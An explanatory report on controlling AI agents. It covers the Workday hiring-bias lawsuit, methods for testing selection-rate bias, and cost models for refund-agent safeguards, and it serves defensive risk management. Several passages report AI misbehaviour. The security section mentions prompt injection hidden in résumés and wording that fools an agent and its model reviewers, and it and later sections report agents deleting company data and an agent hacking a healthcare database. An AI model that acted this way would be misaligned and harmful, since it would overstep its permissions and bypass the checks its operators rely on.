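Workday sells software that employers use to collect and sort job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, sued the company in February 2023. In its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), the US District Court for the Northern District of California summarises his allegations that he applied for more than 100 jobs through employers' Workday pages and was rejected every time, once less than an hour after applying at 12:55 a.m. His résumé includes his 1995 graduation from Morehouse College, a historically Black college, so it could reveal his race and approximate age without stating either.

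The lawsuit over Workday's AI hiring tools now alleges harm to Black applicants, women, people over 40 and people with disabilities, according to Columbus' BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026). The suit relies on disparate impact, a legal theory that covers practices that look neutral but put a protected group at a disadvantage. The plaintiffs do not have to prove intent, but they must show a significant difference between groups, identify the practice responsible, and show that it caused the difference.

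Mobley's run of rejections doesn't establish such a difference. The plaintiffs cite testimony that employers received more than 356 million applications through Workday in 2024 and made more than 27 million offers, or about one offer for every 13 applications. An applicant with those odds each time would have roughly a 1 in 2,700 chance of being rejected 100 times in a row. But many people apply, and some are much weaker candidates than average, so some would be rejected that often even if the screening were fair.

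### How the tools work

The best documented tool is Candidate Skills Match. The same court's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) explains that the tool extracts skills from the job posting and the application, then reports the match to the employer as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, by Maatman, Brown and Underwood, describes two more tools, which Workday gained by buying HiredScore in 2024. Spotlight helps recruiters review candidates, and Fetch suggests people for open jobs. Customers choose whether to turn these features on.

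The plaintiffs also allege that a tool called Workday Assessment Connector can learn which candidates an employer disfavours and recommend fewer people like them. Workday told the court that this tool only connects employers to other companies' AI products.

Software that only labels or suggests candidates is not an agent, because it doesn't carry out actions. The parties dispute how far Workday's software goes beyond that. The plaintiffs point to the company's website, which advertised "automatically dispositioning" candidates, and to rejections that arrived at night. Those rejections might have come from AI, but an employer's fixed rule, such as refusing anyone without a required licence, could also have produced them.

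A hiring agent could read an application, decide against it and send the rejection in one run. Bias tests would be much the same, but the applicant would receive the result before any recruiter had seen it.

### What the court has decided

In 2024 Judge Rita Lin ruled that Workday could be liable as an "agent" of its customers. She used the word in its legal sense of someone who acts on another's behalf, not to mean an AI agent. Lin reasoned that employers could otherwise escape anti-discrimination law by handing decisions to outside software. At that stage, the court had to assume Mobley's factual allegations were true.

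In May 2025 the court provisionally allowed people aged 40 and over to join the age claim as a group, if they had applied through Workday since September 2020. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) describes the legal bar for this step as low. The ruling's only direct effect was to let the plaintiffs notify others who might want to join.

In March 2026, Lin held that job applicants can bring disparate-impact claims under the federal age discrimination law (HR Dive, 2026). In June, she let claims under California law proceed, along with one plaintiff's claim that the tools screen out people with signs of past illness, such as medical leave (*California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*, also by Maatman, Brown and Underwood).

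| Issue | Plaintiffs | Workday | Court so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do the tools put protected groups at a disadvantage? | Yes | No; the tools assess qualifications | Undecided |
| Do the tools take part in rejecting people? | Yes | No; customers decide | Plausible enough for the case to continue |
| Can a software supplier be liable? | Yes | No | Yes, if employers delegated hiring functions to it |
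| Did Workday intend to discriminate? | Yes, in the original claims | No | Claims dismissed |
| Does the age law's ban on disparate impact protect applicants? | Yes | No | Yes |

On 14 September 2026 the plaintiffs asked the court to let them also sue on behalf of much larger classes of applicants. Workday opposed the request on 10 November and asked the court to break up the group suing over age discrimination, which more than 15,000 people have joined (Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026)). Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. The motions concern whether people can sue together, so neither ruling will settle whether the tools are biased.

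### Why outsiders cannot yet measure the effect

According to Workday, the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because the data they obtained does not include it. The company has also told HR Dive that its tools are not trained to use or identify race, age or disability. Leaving out this information removes one direct source of bias, but a college, graduation year or employment gap can still act as a proxy for it. Differences in outcomes between groups are also harder to find without a record of who belongs to which group.

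Workday argues that the plaintiffs' declarations describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had turned on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. This comparison resembles testing a control by switching it off, but it is weak evidence either way because people who join a lawsuit over rejections will mostly report rejections. A proper test would compare the selection rates of older and younger applicants at both sets of employers.

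Workday has tested its tools for bias, but the plaintiffs cannot see the data. In May 2026 a magistrate judge ruled that attorney-client privilege protects it, because Workday's lawyers selected the data and the tests were done for the purpose of legal advice. The judge also found that Workday doesn't control its customers' applicant data, so the plaintiffs have to seek that from the employers. Maatman and colleagues, who work for the law firm Duane Morris, advise other companies to put lawyers in charge of bias testing too. That may protect a supplier in court, but it leaves customers unable to check the results. An employer that buys a screening tool therefore needs to run its own tests or require access to the supplier's results in the contract.

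### Comparing selection rates

The tester first chooses which decision to examine, such as whether the software recommends someone for an interview, and which groups to compare. Combined groups matter too, because a tool could treat Black applicants and women fairly on average but still treat Black women unfairly. Applicants can state their group voluntarily, and the employer can keep those answers away from the screening software.

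The next step is to calculate each group's selection rate, the share of its applicants that the software recommends. Suppose the rates are 30% for group A and 21% for group B. Dividing the lower rate by the higher gives a ratio of 0.70. Under the four-fifths rule, a long-standing American rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.80 is a warning sign.

The ratio alone does not show whether the gap could be due to chance. A standard test divides the gap by the amount of random variation to expect if both groups had the same true rate:

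z = (p₁ − p₂) / √(p̄(1 − p̄)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two groups' selection rates, n₁ and n₂ are their numbers of applicants, and p̄ is the selection rate for both groups together. A value above 1.96 is significant at the 5% level.

| | 500 applicants per group | 50 applicants per group |
|---|---|---|
| Number selected | 150 and 105 | 15 and 10 or 11 |
| z | 3.3 | 1.0 |
| Chance of a gap this large if the true rates are equal | about 0.1% | about 30% |
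| Plausible range for the true ratio (95% confidence) | 0.56 to 0.87 | 0.35 to 1.39 |

With 500 applicants in each group, chance alone would rarely produce a gap this large. Even so, the true ratio could be slightly above 0.80, so a tester can be more confident that a difference exists than that it breaks the four-fifths rule. With 50 applicants in each group, a fair tool could easily produce the same rates.

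A non-significant result does not show that the tool is fair. If the true rates were 30% and 21%, a test with 50 applicants per group would miss the difference more than four times out of five. The sample-size formula for comparing two versions of an agent also works here, and gives about 370 applicants per group for an 80% chance of detecting this difference. Many employers never get that many applicants for one job. They can combine similar jobs, but then have to check whether the groups applied for different ones.

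### Changing only the name

A real difference in selection rates can have a cause other than bias, such as one group having more of the required experience. To rule this out, the tester submits applications that are identical except for a name or another signal of group membership. Any consistent difference in results must then come from that signal.

Suppose a tester submits 100 matched pairs. The software recommends both versions in 18 pairs and neither in 67. In 12 pairs it recommends only the version with a group A name, and in 3 only the version with a group B name. The selection rates are again 30% and 21%. The 85 pairs with equal results don't show which name the software favours, so the test uses only the other 15. If the name made no difference, a split at least as uneven as 12 to 3 would occur about 3.5% of the time. With 100 unrelated applicants in each group and the same rates,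 a gap at least this large would occur by chance about 14% of the time. Matching can therefore detect the same gap with fewer applications.

Over many pairs, the randomness in a model's answers should favour each name about equally often, but repeating each pair a few times gives a clearer result.

*BiasLab* (2026) cites a résumé audit by Kyra Wilson and Aylin Caliskan in which language models favoured White-associated names in 85% of cases and never favoured Black men's names over White men's. The 85% figure measures how often the models showed the preference, not how strong it was. When the researchers cut the résumés to a name and job title, biased outcomes rose by 22.2%, according to TechRepublic's *Recruiters Follow AI's Biased Hiring Recommendations 90% of the Time, Research Says*. Testing only with long, detailed résumés could therefore understate the bias against people at the start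 of their careers.

Names can also affect what a model writes about a candidate. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) compares résumé summaries for candidates from different groups and scores how much "agency" the wording conveys. In one pair of summaries from GPT-4o-mini, the candidate suited to an "innovative" environment scored 0.97 and the one suited to a "communicative" environment scored 0.06. Because a few words can change the score this much, testers should also check whether the wording changes who gets an interview.

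Matched-name tests and comparisons of selection rates are worth combining because each can miss bias that the other reveals. For example, if a tool marks people down for gaps in employment, two résumés with the same gap but different names will do equally badly. But people who took medical leave may have a lower selection rate as a group. Comparing the rates would show the difference but not its cause, which the tester could then look for by submitting matched applications with and without the gap.

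Both methods depend on choosing the right groups. *LLM Nepotism in Organizational Governance* (2026) found that models screening résumés favoured candidates who expressed trust in AI, even when qualifications matched. A test limited to race, sex, age and disability could easily miss that preference.

### Whether human review can replace bias testing

Employers often rely on recruiters to correct bad recommendations from AI hiring tools. The University of Washington (2025) cites one survey in which 80% of organisations using these tools said they did not reject applicants without human review. Researchers at the university tested whether such review corrects bias.

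For *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues recruited 575 people online to choose candidates for 16 jobs, and 528 provided usable data. Eight of the jobs were high-status, such as nurse practitioner, and eight were low-status, such as housekeeper. In each scenario, participants had four minutes to choose three of five candidates for an interview. Two white men and two Black, Asian or Hispanic men were equally qualified, and the fifth candidate was plainly unqualified. Candidates' names and their membership of student or cultural groups signalled their race.

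Each person first chose candidates without advice. In the next three scenarios, they saw recommendations that were neutral, moderately biased or severely biased, in random order. The researchers simulated the recommendations, basing the moderate bias on how three real language models had ranked résumés. They also tested the same amount of bias in the opposite direction. The researchers excluded scenarios in which people had picked the unqualified candidate or had seen faulty recommendations, which left 1,526 scenarios.

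The table shows how often people chose more white than non-white candidates, as estimated by the researchers' statistical model.

| AI advice | How often the AI favoured white candidates | People's choices, high-status jobs | People's choices, low-status jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% | 41% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% | 54% |
| Moderately favours white candidates | 74–77% | 75% | 70% |
| Moderately favours non-white candidates | 24–26% | 25% | 23% |
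| Severely favours white candidates | 100% | 90% | 85% |
| Severely favours non-white candidates | 0% | 9% | 14% |

People showed no significant racial preference when they had no AI advice or neutral advice. When the advice was moderately biased, they followed it so closely that their choices did not differ significantly from the AI's. They resisted severely biased advice slightly, but still followed it about 90% of the time for high-status jobs. Even people who rated the advice as poor were influenced by it.

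Approval fatigue is an unlikely explanation, since each person completed only four scenarios. A better one is that the bias is visible only across many decisions, because choosing the recommended candidates from any one shortlist is reasonable when all four are equally good. The findings may not apply to all hiring decisions. Recruiters might depart from the advice more often when it favours a weaker candidate, or when they have to work with the person they choose.

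The participants were also not mainly professional recruiters, although Wilson and colleagues found no sign that hiring experience changed the results. The university says bias fell by 13% when people first took an implicit association test, which measures automatic associations between groups and ideas. None of the individual comparisons behind that figure was statistically significant, so it is weak support for such training.

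The experiment is good evidence that a recruiter who sees the AI's advice is not an independent check on its bias. An employer should therefore measure the recruiters' final choices as well as the software's recommendations. It could also have recruiters judge a sample of applications before seeing any advice. The sample should include some applications that the software ranked low, because recruiters who see only the candidates it put forward cannot choose anyone it wrongly left out.

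### What hiring laws require

The federal laws in the Workday case prohibit discrimination but do not require a particular test for hiring software. An employer can break them without knowing that its software is biased, because disparate impact does not require intent. Under the 2024 ruling, an employer that uses an outside supplier is still responsible, and the supplier may be liable too.

New York City's Local Law 144 requires an independent bias audit within the year before an employer uses certain automated hiring tools. The audit compares results by sex and by race or ethnicity, but it doesn't have to cover age or disability. A tool could therefore pass the audit and still disadvantage older applicants, which is the kind of harm alleged by the 15,000 people in the Workday age claim. Penalties can reach $1,500 per violation per day, according to Mills (2026) in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets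 15,000 Workday Claims*.

Mills also reports that a Connecticut law, SB 5, has barred employers since 1 October 2026 from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims. Employers there cannot defend a decision by saying that the software made it, so they have a strong reason to test the software first.

### How bias testing can help security, and what it misses

OWASP counts bias as a security matter only where an attack may be the cause. An attacker could make a hiring system treat groups differently by altering its training data or standing instructions. Suppose a tool recommends 30% of applicants in group A and 29% in group B in March, but 30% and 21% in June. The applicants may have changed, the supplier may have updated the model, or someone may have tampered with the system.

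Rerunning March's matched applications helps to narrow down the cause. If the results are the same, a change in the applicants is more likely. If they differ, something in the system has changed. The owner can then follow up the bias test's warning by comparing the current model version, instructions and data with saved copies to see whether anyone made an unauthorised change.

Bias testing will rarely reveal an attack that helps one person. *Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?* (2026) describes instructions planted in résumés that tell the model to mark the candidate as a perfect match. If this gets one extra person recommended from a group of 500, the group's selection rate rises by only 0.2 percentage points. A test for prompt injection is much more likely to detect the attack.

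Security controls can themselves be biased. For example, a fraud monitor might treat an unusual name, a foreign address or a shared internet connection as suspicious. Suppose it checks 1,000 honest applicants in each of two groups and blocks 20 in one and 60 in the other. The overall false denial rate of 4% doesn't show that the groups' rates are 2% and 6%. The comparison should include only honest applicants, because a group with more real fraud would have more correct blocks. To find out who was honest, someone has to investigate the blocked cases without relying on the monitor's decision.

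Making the monitor less strict for everyone would let more fraud through, but better evidence, such as a verified identity document, could reduce both missed fraud and false alarms. The owner should then compare the groups again, since one may find the new evidence harder to provide.

A bias test would not detect most data theft or destruction, because an agent that sends every résumé to an attacker or deletes the applicant database harms all groups alike. Agents have deleted other companies' data in incidents at Replit and PocketOS. Preventing such actions requires limits on what the agent can send and delete.

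## Choosing a package for a particular deployment

The right combination of controls depends on what the agent can do. For example, a payment limit is useless for an agent that can't make payments. An agent that screens job applicants can treat thousands of them unfairly even if it has almost no dangerous permissions. An organisation can start by identifying what the agent does, then add controls one at a time, as long as the harm each one prevents outweighs its drawbacks.

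### A procedure in five steps

1. List every action the agent can take, including those nobody intends it to use.
2. Rate each action by how much harm it could do and how hard the harm would be to undo.
3. Remove any access the task doesn't need.
4. Work out how the remaining actions could still go wrong, whether through an attack, a mistake, a model update or unequal treatment.
5. Take the most costly remaining failure and add the control least likely to fail for the same reason as those already in place. Repeat until the next control would cost more than it saves.

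*AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026), a legal analysis, also starts with an inventory of the agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and the people it affects. Singapore's framework for agents, summarised in LatticeFlow's *IMDA / Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, rates each use by likelihood and impact, and takes account of whether actions are reversible. It also notes that some tasks don't need an agent, because ordinary software with fixed steps does them better.

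Some organisations use a quicker method. The bank Bradesco sorts AI projects with a tree of questions, such as whether a project uses personal data and whether a person must stay involved. Each combination of answers leads to a risk level and a set of controls (Markovic, 2026, *AI tests the limits of enterprise security governance*). This saves time when there are many projects, but someone still has to check that the controls in each set don't share a weakness.

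### A support agent that issues refunds

Suppose an online shop has an agent that handles 1,000 customer requests a day and can issue refunds. All figures in this example are invented. The supplier's standard connection gives the agent access to the shop's whole customer system.

| Action | Possible harm | Can the shop undo it? | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the customer's own orders | Small | No, but the customer may see them anyway | Keep |
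| Read other customers' orders | Large, because personal data could leak | No | Remove |
| Reply to the customer | Medium, if the agent makes a wrong promise | Partly, with a correction | Keep |
| Refund the card that paid for the order | Medium | Rarely | Keep, up to the price paid |
| Refund a different card | Large | Rarely | Remove and leave to staff |
| Edit or delete order records | Large | Only from a backup | Remove |

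The shop's database and payment system enforce these decisions. The main remaining risk is that the agent pays a refund the customer isn't owed, usually because the customer lied and sometimes because the agent misread the policy. On a normal day, the agent would pay 200 legitimate refunds and 10 wrongful ones. Each wrongful refund costs the shop €60. A reviewer costs €30 an hour, and blocking a legitimate refund costs €5 in extra work and lost goodwill.

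The shop considers three packages:

- **Two model reviewers.** Models from different companies read each conversation, and either can block the refund. Each misses 3 of the 10 wrongful refunds when used alone. Because both read the same conversation, 2 get past both, compared with about 1 if their failures were independent.
- **Approval of every refund.** An employee spends a minute on each of the 210 refunds and misses 6 of the wrongful ones.
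- **Records check.** Software pays a refund if warehouse or courier records support the claim, and otherwise holds it for an employee. It holds 31 legitimate refunds and 9 wrongful ones. The employee spends four minutes on each and catches 7 of the 9. The tenth wrongful refund goes to someone who returned an empty box, which the warehouse recorded as a return.

| Per day | Two model reviewers | Approval of every refund | Records check |
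|---|---|---|---|
| Software | €40 | €0 | €30 |
| Reviewer time | €0 | €105 | €80 |
| False denials | €80 (16 refunds) | €10 (2 refunds) | €10 (2 refunds) |
| Cost of the package | €120 | €115 | €120 |
| Wrongful refunds still paid | €120 (2 refunds) | €360 (6 refunds) | €180 (3 refunds) |
| Total | €240 | €475 | €300 |

On a normal day, the two model reviewers are the cheapest choice, but both depend on a conversation that the customer partly writes. Suppose someone finds wording that fools the agent and both reviewers, and posts it online. The next day, 300 people try it and 250 succeed, which costs the shop €15,000.

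With the records check, perhaps 30 of the 300 claims would have a supporting record, and the shop would lose €1,800. The other 270 would wait for an employee, who would notice the sudden queue and reject them. The records check costs €60 more on a normal day, or €21,900 a year, but saves €13,200 on a day with an attack like this, so it is the cheaper package if such attacks happen at least twice a year.

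The shop could instead combine the two model reviewers with a ceiling of 250 refunds a day. If false and honest claims arrived evenly mixed, this would cut the loss from €15,000 to about €8,600. The records check would then be cheaper only if there were four or more attacks a year. However, the ceiling would delay refunds to honest customers.

Having an employee approve every refund is a poor choice in either case. Even if the employee stopped every false claim on the day of an attack, this package would cost less than two model reviewers without a ceiling only if the shop were attacked at least six times a year.

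### When another control is not worth its price

A further control is worth adding if

nL > c + h + dk

where n is the number of wrongful actions it newly stops per day, L is the loss from each, c is its running cost, h is the cost of reviewers' time, d is the number of legitimate actions it newly blocks, and k is the cost of each of those.

Suppose the shop already has the records check and is considering adding one model reviewer to examine each refund just before payment. The reviewer would cost €20 a day to run and would block 10 legitimate refunds, for a total cost of €70. Used alone, it stops 70% of wrongful refunds. If it stopped the same share of the three that remain after the records check, it would save €126 and be worth buying.

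But each of those three refunds has either a supporting record or an employee who already believed the claim, so they are probably harder than average to recognise as wrongful. If the model catches only one of them, it saves €60, which is less than its €70 cost. A furniture shop that loses €200 on each wrongful refund should still buy it. The first shop might do better to weigh returned parcels. If this caught half of the empty boxes, it would save €30 a day and be worth having if it cost less than that.

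The formula is less useful for rare disasters, because nobody can estimate their frequency well. Removing the agent's permission to delete order records has almost no downside, so the shop can do it without calculating how often the agent might delete them.

None of the three packages would detect an agent that starts refusing refunds it should pay, because they check only the refunds it tries to issue. Continuous validation can. A round of 590 test conversations is enough to detect a rise in errors from 2% to 5%, and might cost €30 to run plus €30 for an hour of someone's time. Weekly rounds would then cost less than €9 a day, not counting extra rounds after updates. The shop can add matched conversations to test for bias.

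### Staffing the controls

The records check needs an average of 160 minutes of review a day, but a reviewer has to be available on weekends and holidays too. If nobody is, the refunds should wait. Singapore's framework likewise recommends refusing an action when the people who approve it can't be reached.

The framework also recommends tracking how often reviewers overrule the agent and how quickly they decide, as LatticeFlow sets out. In the example, the employee rejects 9 of the 40 refunds held each day. If that fell to one or two, the shop should find out whether customers had become more honest or the employee had stopped checking the requests.

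The shop also can't rely on a quick response to an alert. A survey of 600 security chiefs for the security company Trellix found that detection and response took 15 hours on average (Pogorelec, 2026, *Most companies count AI agents as insiders*). Most of the false claims in the example could succeed in that time unless software automatically held the refunds.

### Other agents need different priorities

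Once an organisation has removed access that its agent plainly doesn't need, the best use of its remaining time and money depends on the agent's task. The table gives a reasonable order of priority for each agent, with 1 the highest.

| Agent | Least privilege | Oversight | Continuous validation | Bias testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund agent | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Read-only research assistant | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
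| Coding agent | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Agent that ranks job applicants | 4 | 2 | 3 | 1 |

A research assistant that can't change anything could still leak data if it can read private documents and open any website, because it could include the data in a web address it opens. The organisation can prevent this by not allowing both kinds of access in the same task. The main remaining concern is wrong answers, and the organisation can check whether they are becoming more common by testing the assistant on questions with known answers. Approving each search would waste a reviewer's time.

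A coding agent can do much more damage with a single action, as happened at Replit and PocketOS. A sandbox, separate credentials for live systems and protected backups therefore come before any review of the agent's plans and commands.

For an agent that ranks applicants, tight permissions are easy to arrange but do little about unfair rankings. Bias testing comes first, and recruiters should judge some applications before they see the agent's advice. The agent still shouldn't have permission to send rejections.

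### What suppliers and their customers can each do

Few organisations can apply all four controls without help from their supplier.

| Control | Supplier | Deploying organisation |
|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | Offers credentials limited to particular operations | Chooses the narrowest ones and keeps others away from the agent |
| Oversight | Builds holds that the agent can't bypass and shows reviewers what an action will affect | Decides which actions to hold and provides reviewers |
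| Continuous validation | Tests new versions, announces changes and keeps old versions available | Tests the whole system on its own tasks |
| Bias testing | Tests the product on many groups and shares the results | Compares outcomes for its own customers or applicants |

The contract is the best place to settle these responsibilities. A customer has more power to negotiate notice of model updates or access to bias results before it signs. If the supplier refuses, the customer can give the agent less access or choose another product.

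The court in the Workday case ruled that a supplier can be liable for an agent too, although Raghu Nandakumara of the security company Illumio argues that responsibility always lies with the organisation that switched the agent on, and never with the supplier (Zorz (2026), in *AI agent permissions are outrunning security*). Nandakumara more usefully divides responsibility inside the organisation. The business leader who approved the agent answers for its results, while the head of security is responsible for its access and for how quickly staff can stop it. In the refund example, the head of customer service would therefore answer for the wrongful refunds.

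### Which duties the EU AI Act fixes

The EU AI Act covers agents under its rules for AI systems and general-purpose models, not as a separate category, according to the European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* The Commission's views on agents are still preliminary. A company's duties depend largely on what the agent is for and whether the company supplies or uses it.

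Since 2 August 2026, transparency rules have applied to agents that interact with people, such as the shop's refund agent. The rules are meant to help people recognise when they are dealing with AI.

Stricter rules cover high-risk systems, including those used in employment, but most don't apply yet. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as ranking job applicants, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices. The other three agents would usually fall outside the high-risk category. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the Commission's draft guidelines say that whether a system falls under an Annex III use depends on its intended purpose.

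Employers that use a high-risk ranking agent will have several duties, set out in the European Commission's *Article 26*. They must:

- give the job of oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support;
- monitor the agent, and suspend it and notify the supplier and authorities if they have reason to think it presents a risk;
- keep the logs they control for at least six months;
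- make sure that any input data they control is relevant and sufficiently representative;
- tell applicants that they are subject to the system.

Article 14, as reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, requires the supplier to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively, and to help reviewers stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. Awareness may not be enough, because advice influenced people in the University of Washington's hiring experiment even when they rated it as poor.

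The privacy association IAPP warns that "an organizational chart is not an oversight control". Companies need a named reviewer with the authority to step in, a clear trigger for doing so, and a record of what happened. These details also matter outside hiring, as when OpenAI's staff investigated an alert in June 2026 but let the test continue.

The amended Act also allows organisations to use sensitive personal data, such as ethnic origin, to find and correct bias. They may do so only if it is strictly necessary and other data wouldn't work, and they must restrict access and delete the data afterwards. This permits deployers to test for bias but doesn't require them to, whereas suppliers of high-risk systems must look for it.

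An organisation can take on a supplier's duties without meaning to. Freshfields, a law firm, says this can happen when an organisation puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. If the shop used its support agent to rank job applicants, it could become the legal provider of a high-risk system. The original supplier would have to help with documents and technical access, unless it had clearly ruled out high-risk uses.

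High-risk systems already in use before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Frequent updates could make it hard to tell whether an agent is still exempt. *AI Agents Under EU Law* concludes that high-risk agents whose behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace can't currently meet the Act's requirements. Employers therefore have both a legal and a practical reason to record changes and test results.

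Article 26 doesn't set a maximum error rate or require employers to limit an agent's permissions. An employer could follow it and still have a package in which every control fails for the same reason.

### What organisations do in practice

Surveys from 2026 suggest that many organisations have given agents authority faster than they have added controls. *Illumio warns AI authority is outpacing security controls* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports on Illumio's survey. The research firm Enterprise Management Associates ran another for Cequence. SecurityBrief UK describes a third, which the Cloud Security Alliance ran for Token Security.

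| Sponsor | Respondents | Findings |
|---|---|---|
| Illumio | 1,100 IT and security decision-makers in 10 markets | 70% let AI take decisions and actions that would have needed human approval a year earlier; 49% can see and audit every action an agent takes |
| Cequence | 202 IT and security decision-makers at organisations with at least 1,000 employees | 94% are confident that their agents have no more access than they need; 33% give agents only the access they need |
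| Token Security | 418 IT and security professionals | 68% say they have strong visibility of their agents; 82% found agents they hadn't known about in the past year |

All three sponsors sell security products, so they benefit if customers see a large problem. The contradictions between respondents' answers are harder to dismiss. In the Illumio survey, 84% said they could see how AI systems access data, but far fewer said they could audit every action.

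The 70% figure would include a company that stopped requiring approval for just one minor action, so it doesn't mean that 70% of organisations let agents do everything without approval. Darktrace, another security company, found that only 14% of security professionals let AI act independently in their security operations, while 70% let it act with human approval.

Illumio also found that only a quarter of respondents named explicitly defined permissions as one of their two main controls, the lowest share for any option. Zorz finds this odd because most respondents thought limiting access mattered more than predicting every threat. But the result is weak evidence that organisations neglect access limits, because respondents could choose only two controls and containment outside the agent, which also limits access, was among the most popular. Cequence's finding that only 33% apply least privilege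 is more direct evidence.

### Caution and the case for wider use

The six government agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk tasks. Recent incidents support their caution. *After recent hacks, enterprises need to gain control of their own AI* (O'Flaherty, 2026) reports that an OpenAI agent hacked an Australian national healthcare database while doing research. The hack became public in September. However, SecureWorld's *Enterprises Say Their AI Agents Are Secure; the Data Say Otherwise* reports that only 2.5% of companies in the Cequence survey had paused deployment over concerns about risk or governance.

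Companies that want to use agents more widely argue that slow approval also creates risks. Amazon's cloud business AWS, which sells AI services, interviewed 154 executives at 128 organisations. AWS warns in its report that when a two-week experiment has to wait a month for approval, some teams stop asking, as Markovic describes. The agents then run without review. The unknown agents in the Token Security survey fit this explanation, but staff may also have set them up without realising they needed approval.

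The two sides agree on much of the method. AWS also recommends starting with human approval, setting limits outside the agent, and extending the agent's autonomy only after it proves reliable. It compares this to a new employee's probation. However, a good record does not predict how the agent will handle a new attack, a limitation that also applies to the agencies' phased deployment.

They disagree mainly about which tasks are safe enough, which depends partly on what the agent can access. With the supplier's standard connection, the shop's refund agent could leak or delete its customer records, so the agencies' advice would rule it out. With narrow permissions and the records check, one mistake costs at most the price of an order, and if false claims suddenly surged, most would wait for a person to review them. That is a reasonable risk for many shops. Organisations can reduce the pressure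 to avoid review by approving low-risk agents within days and keeping the slower process for agents whose worst mistakes would be too damaging or impossible to undo.
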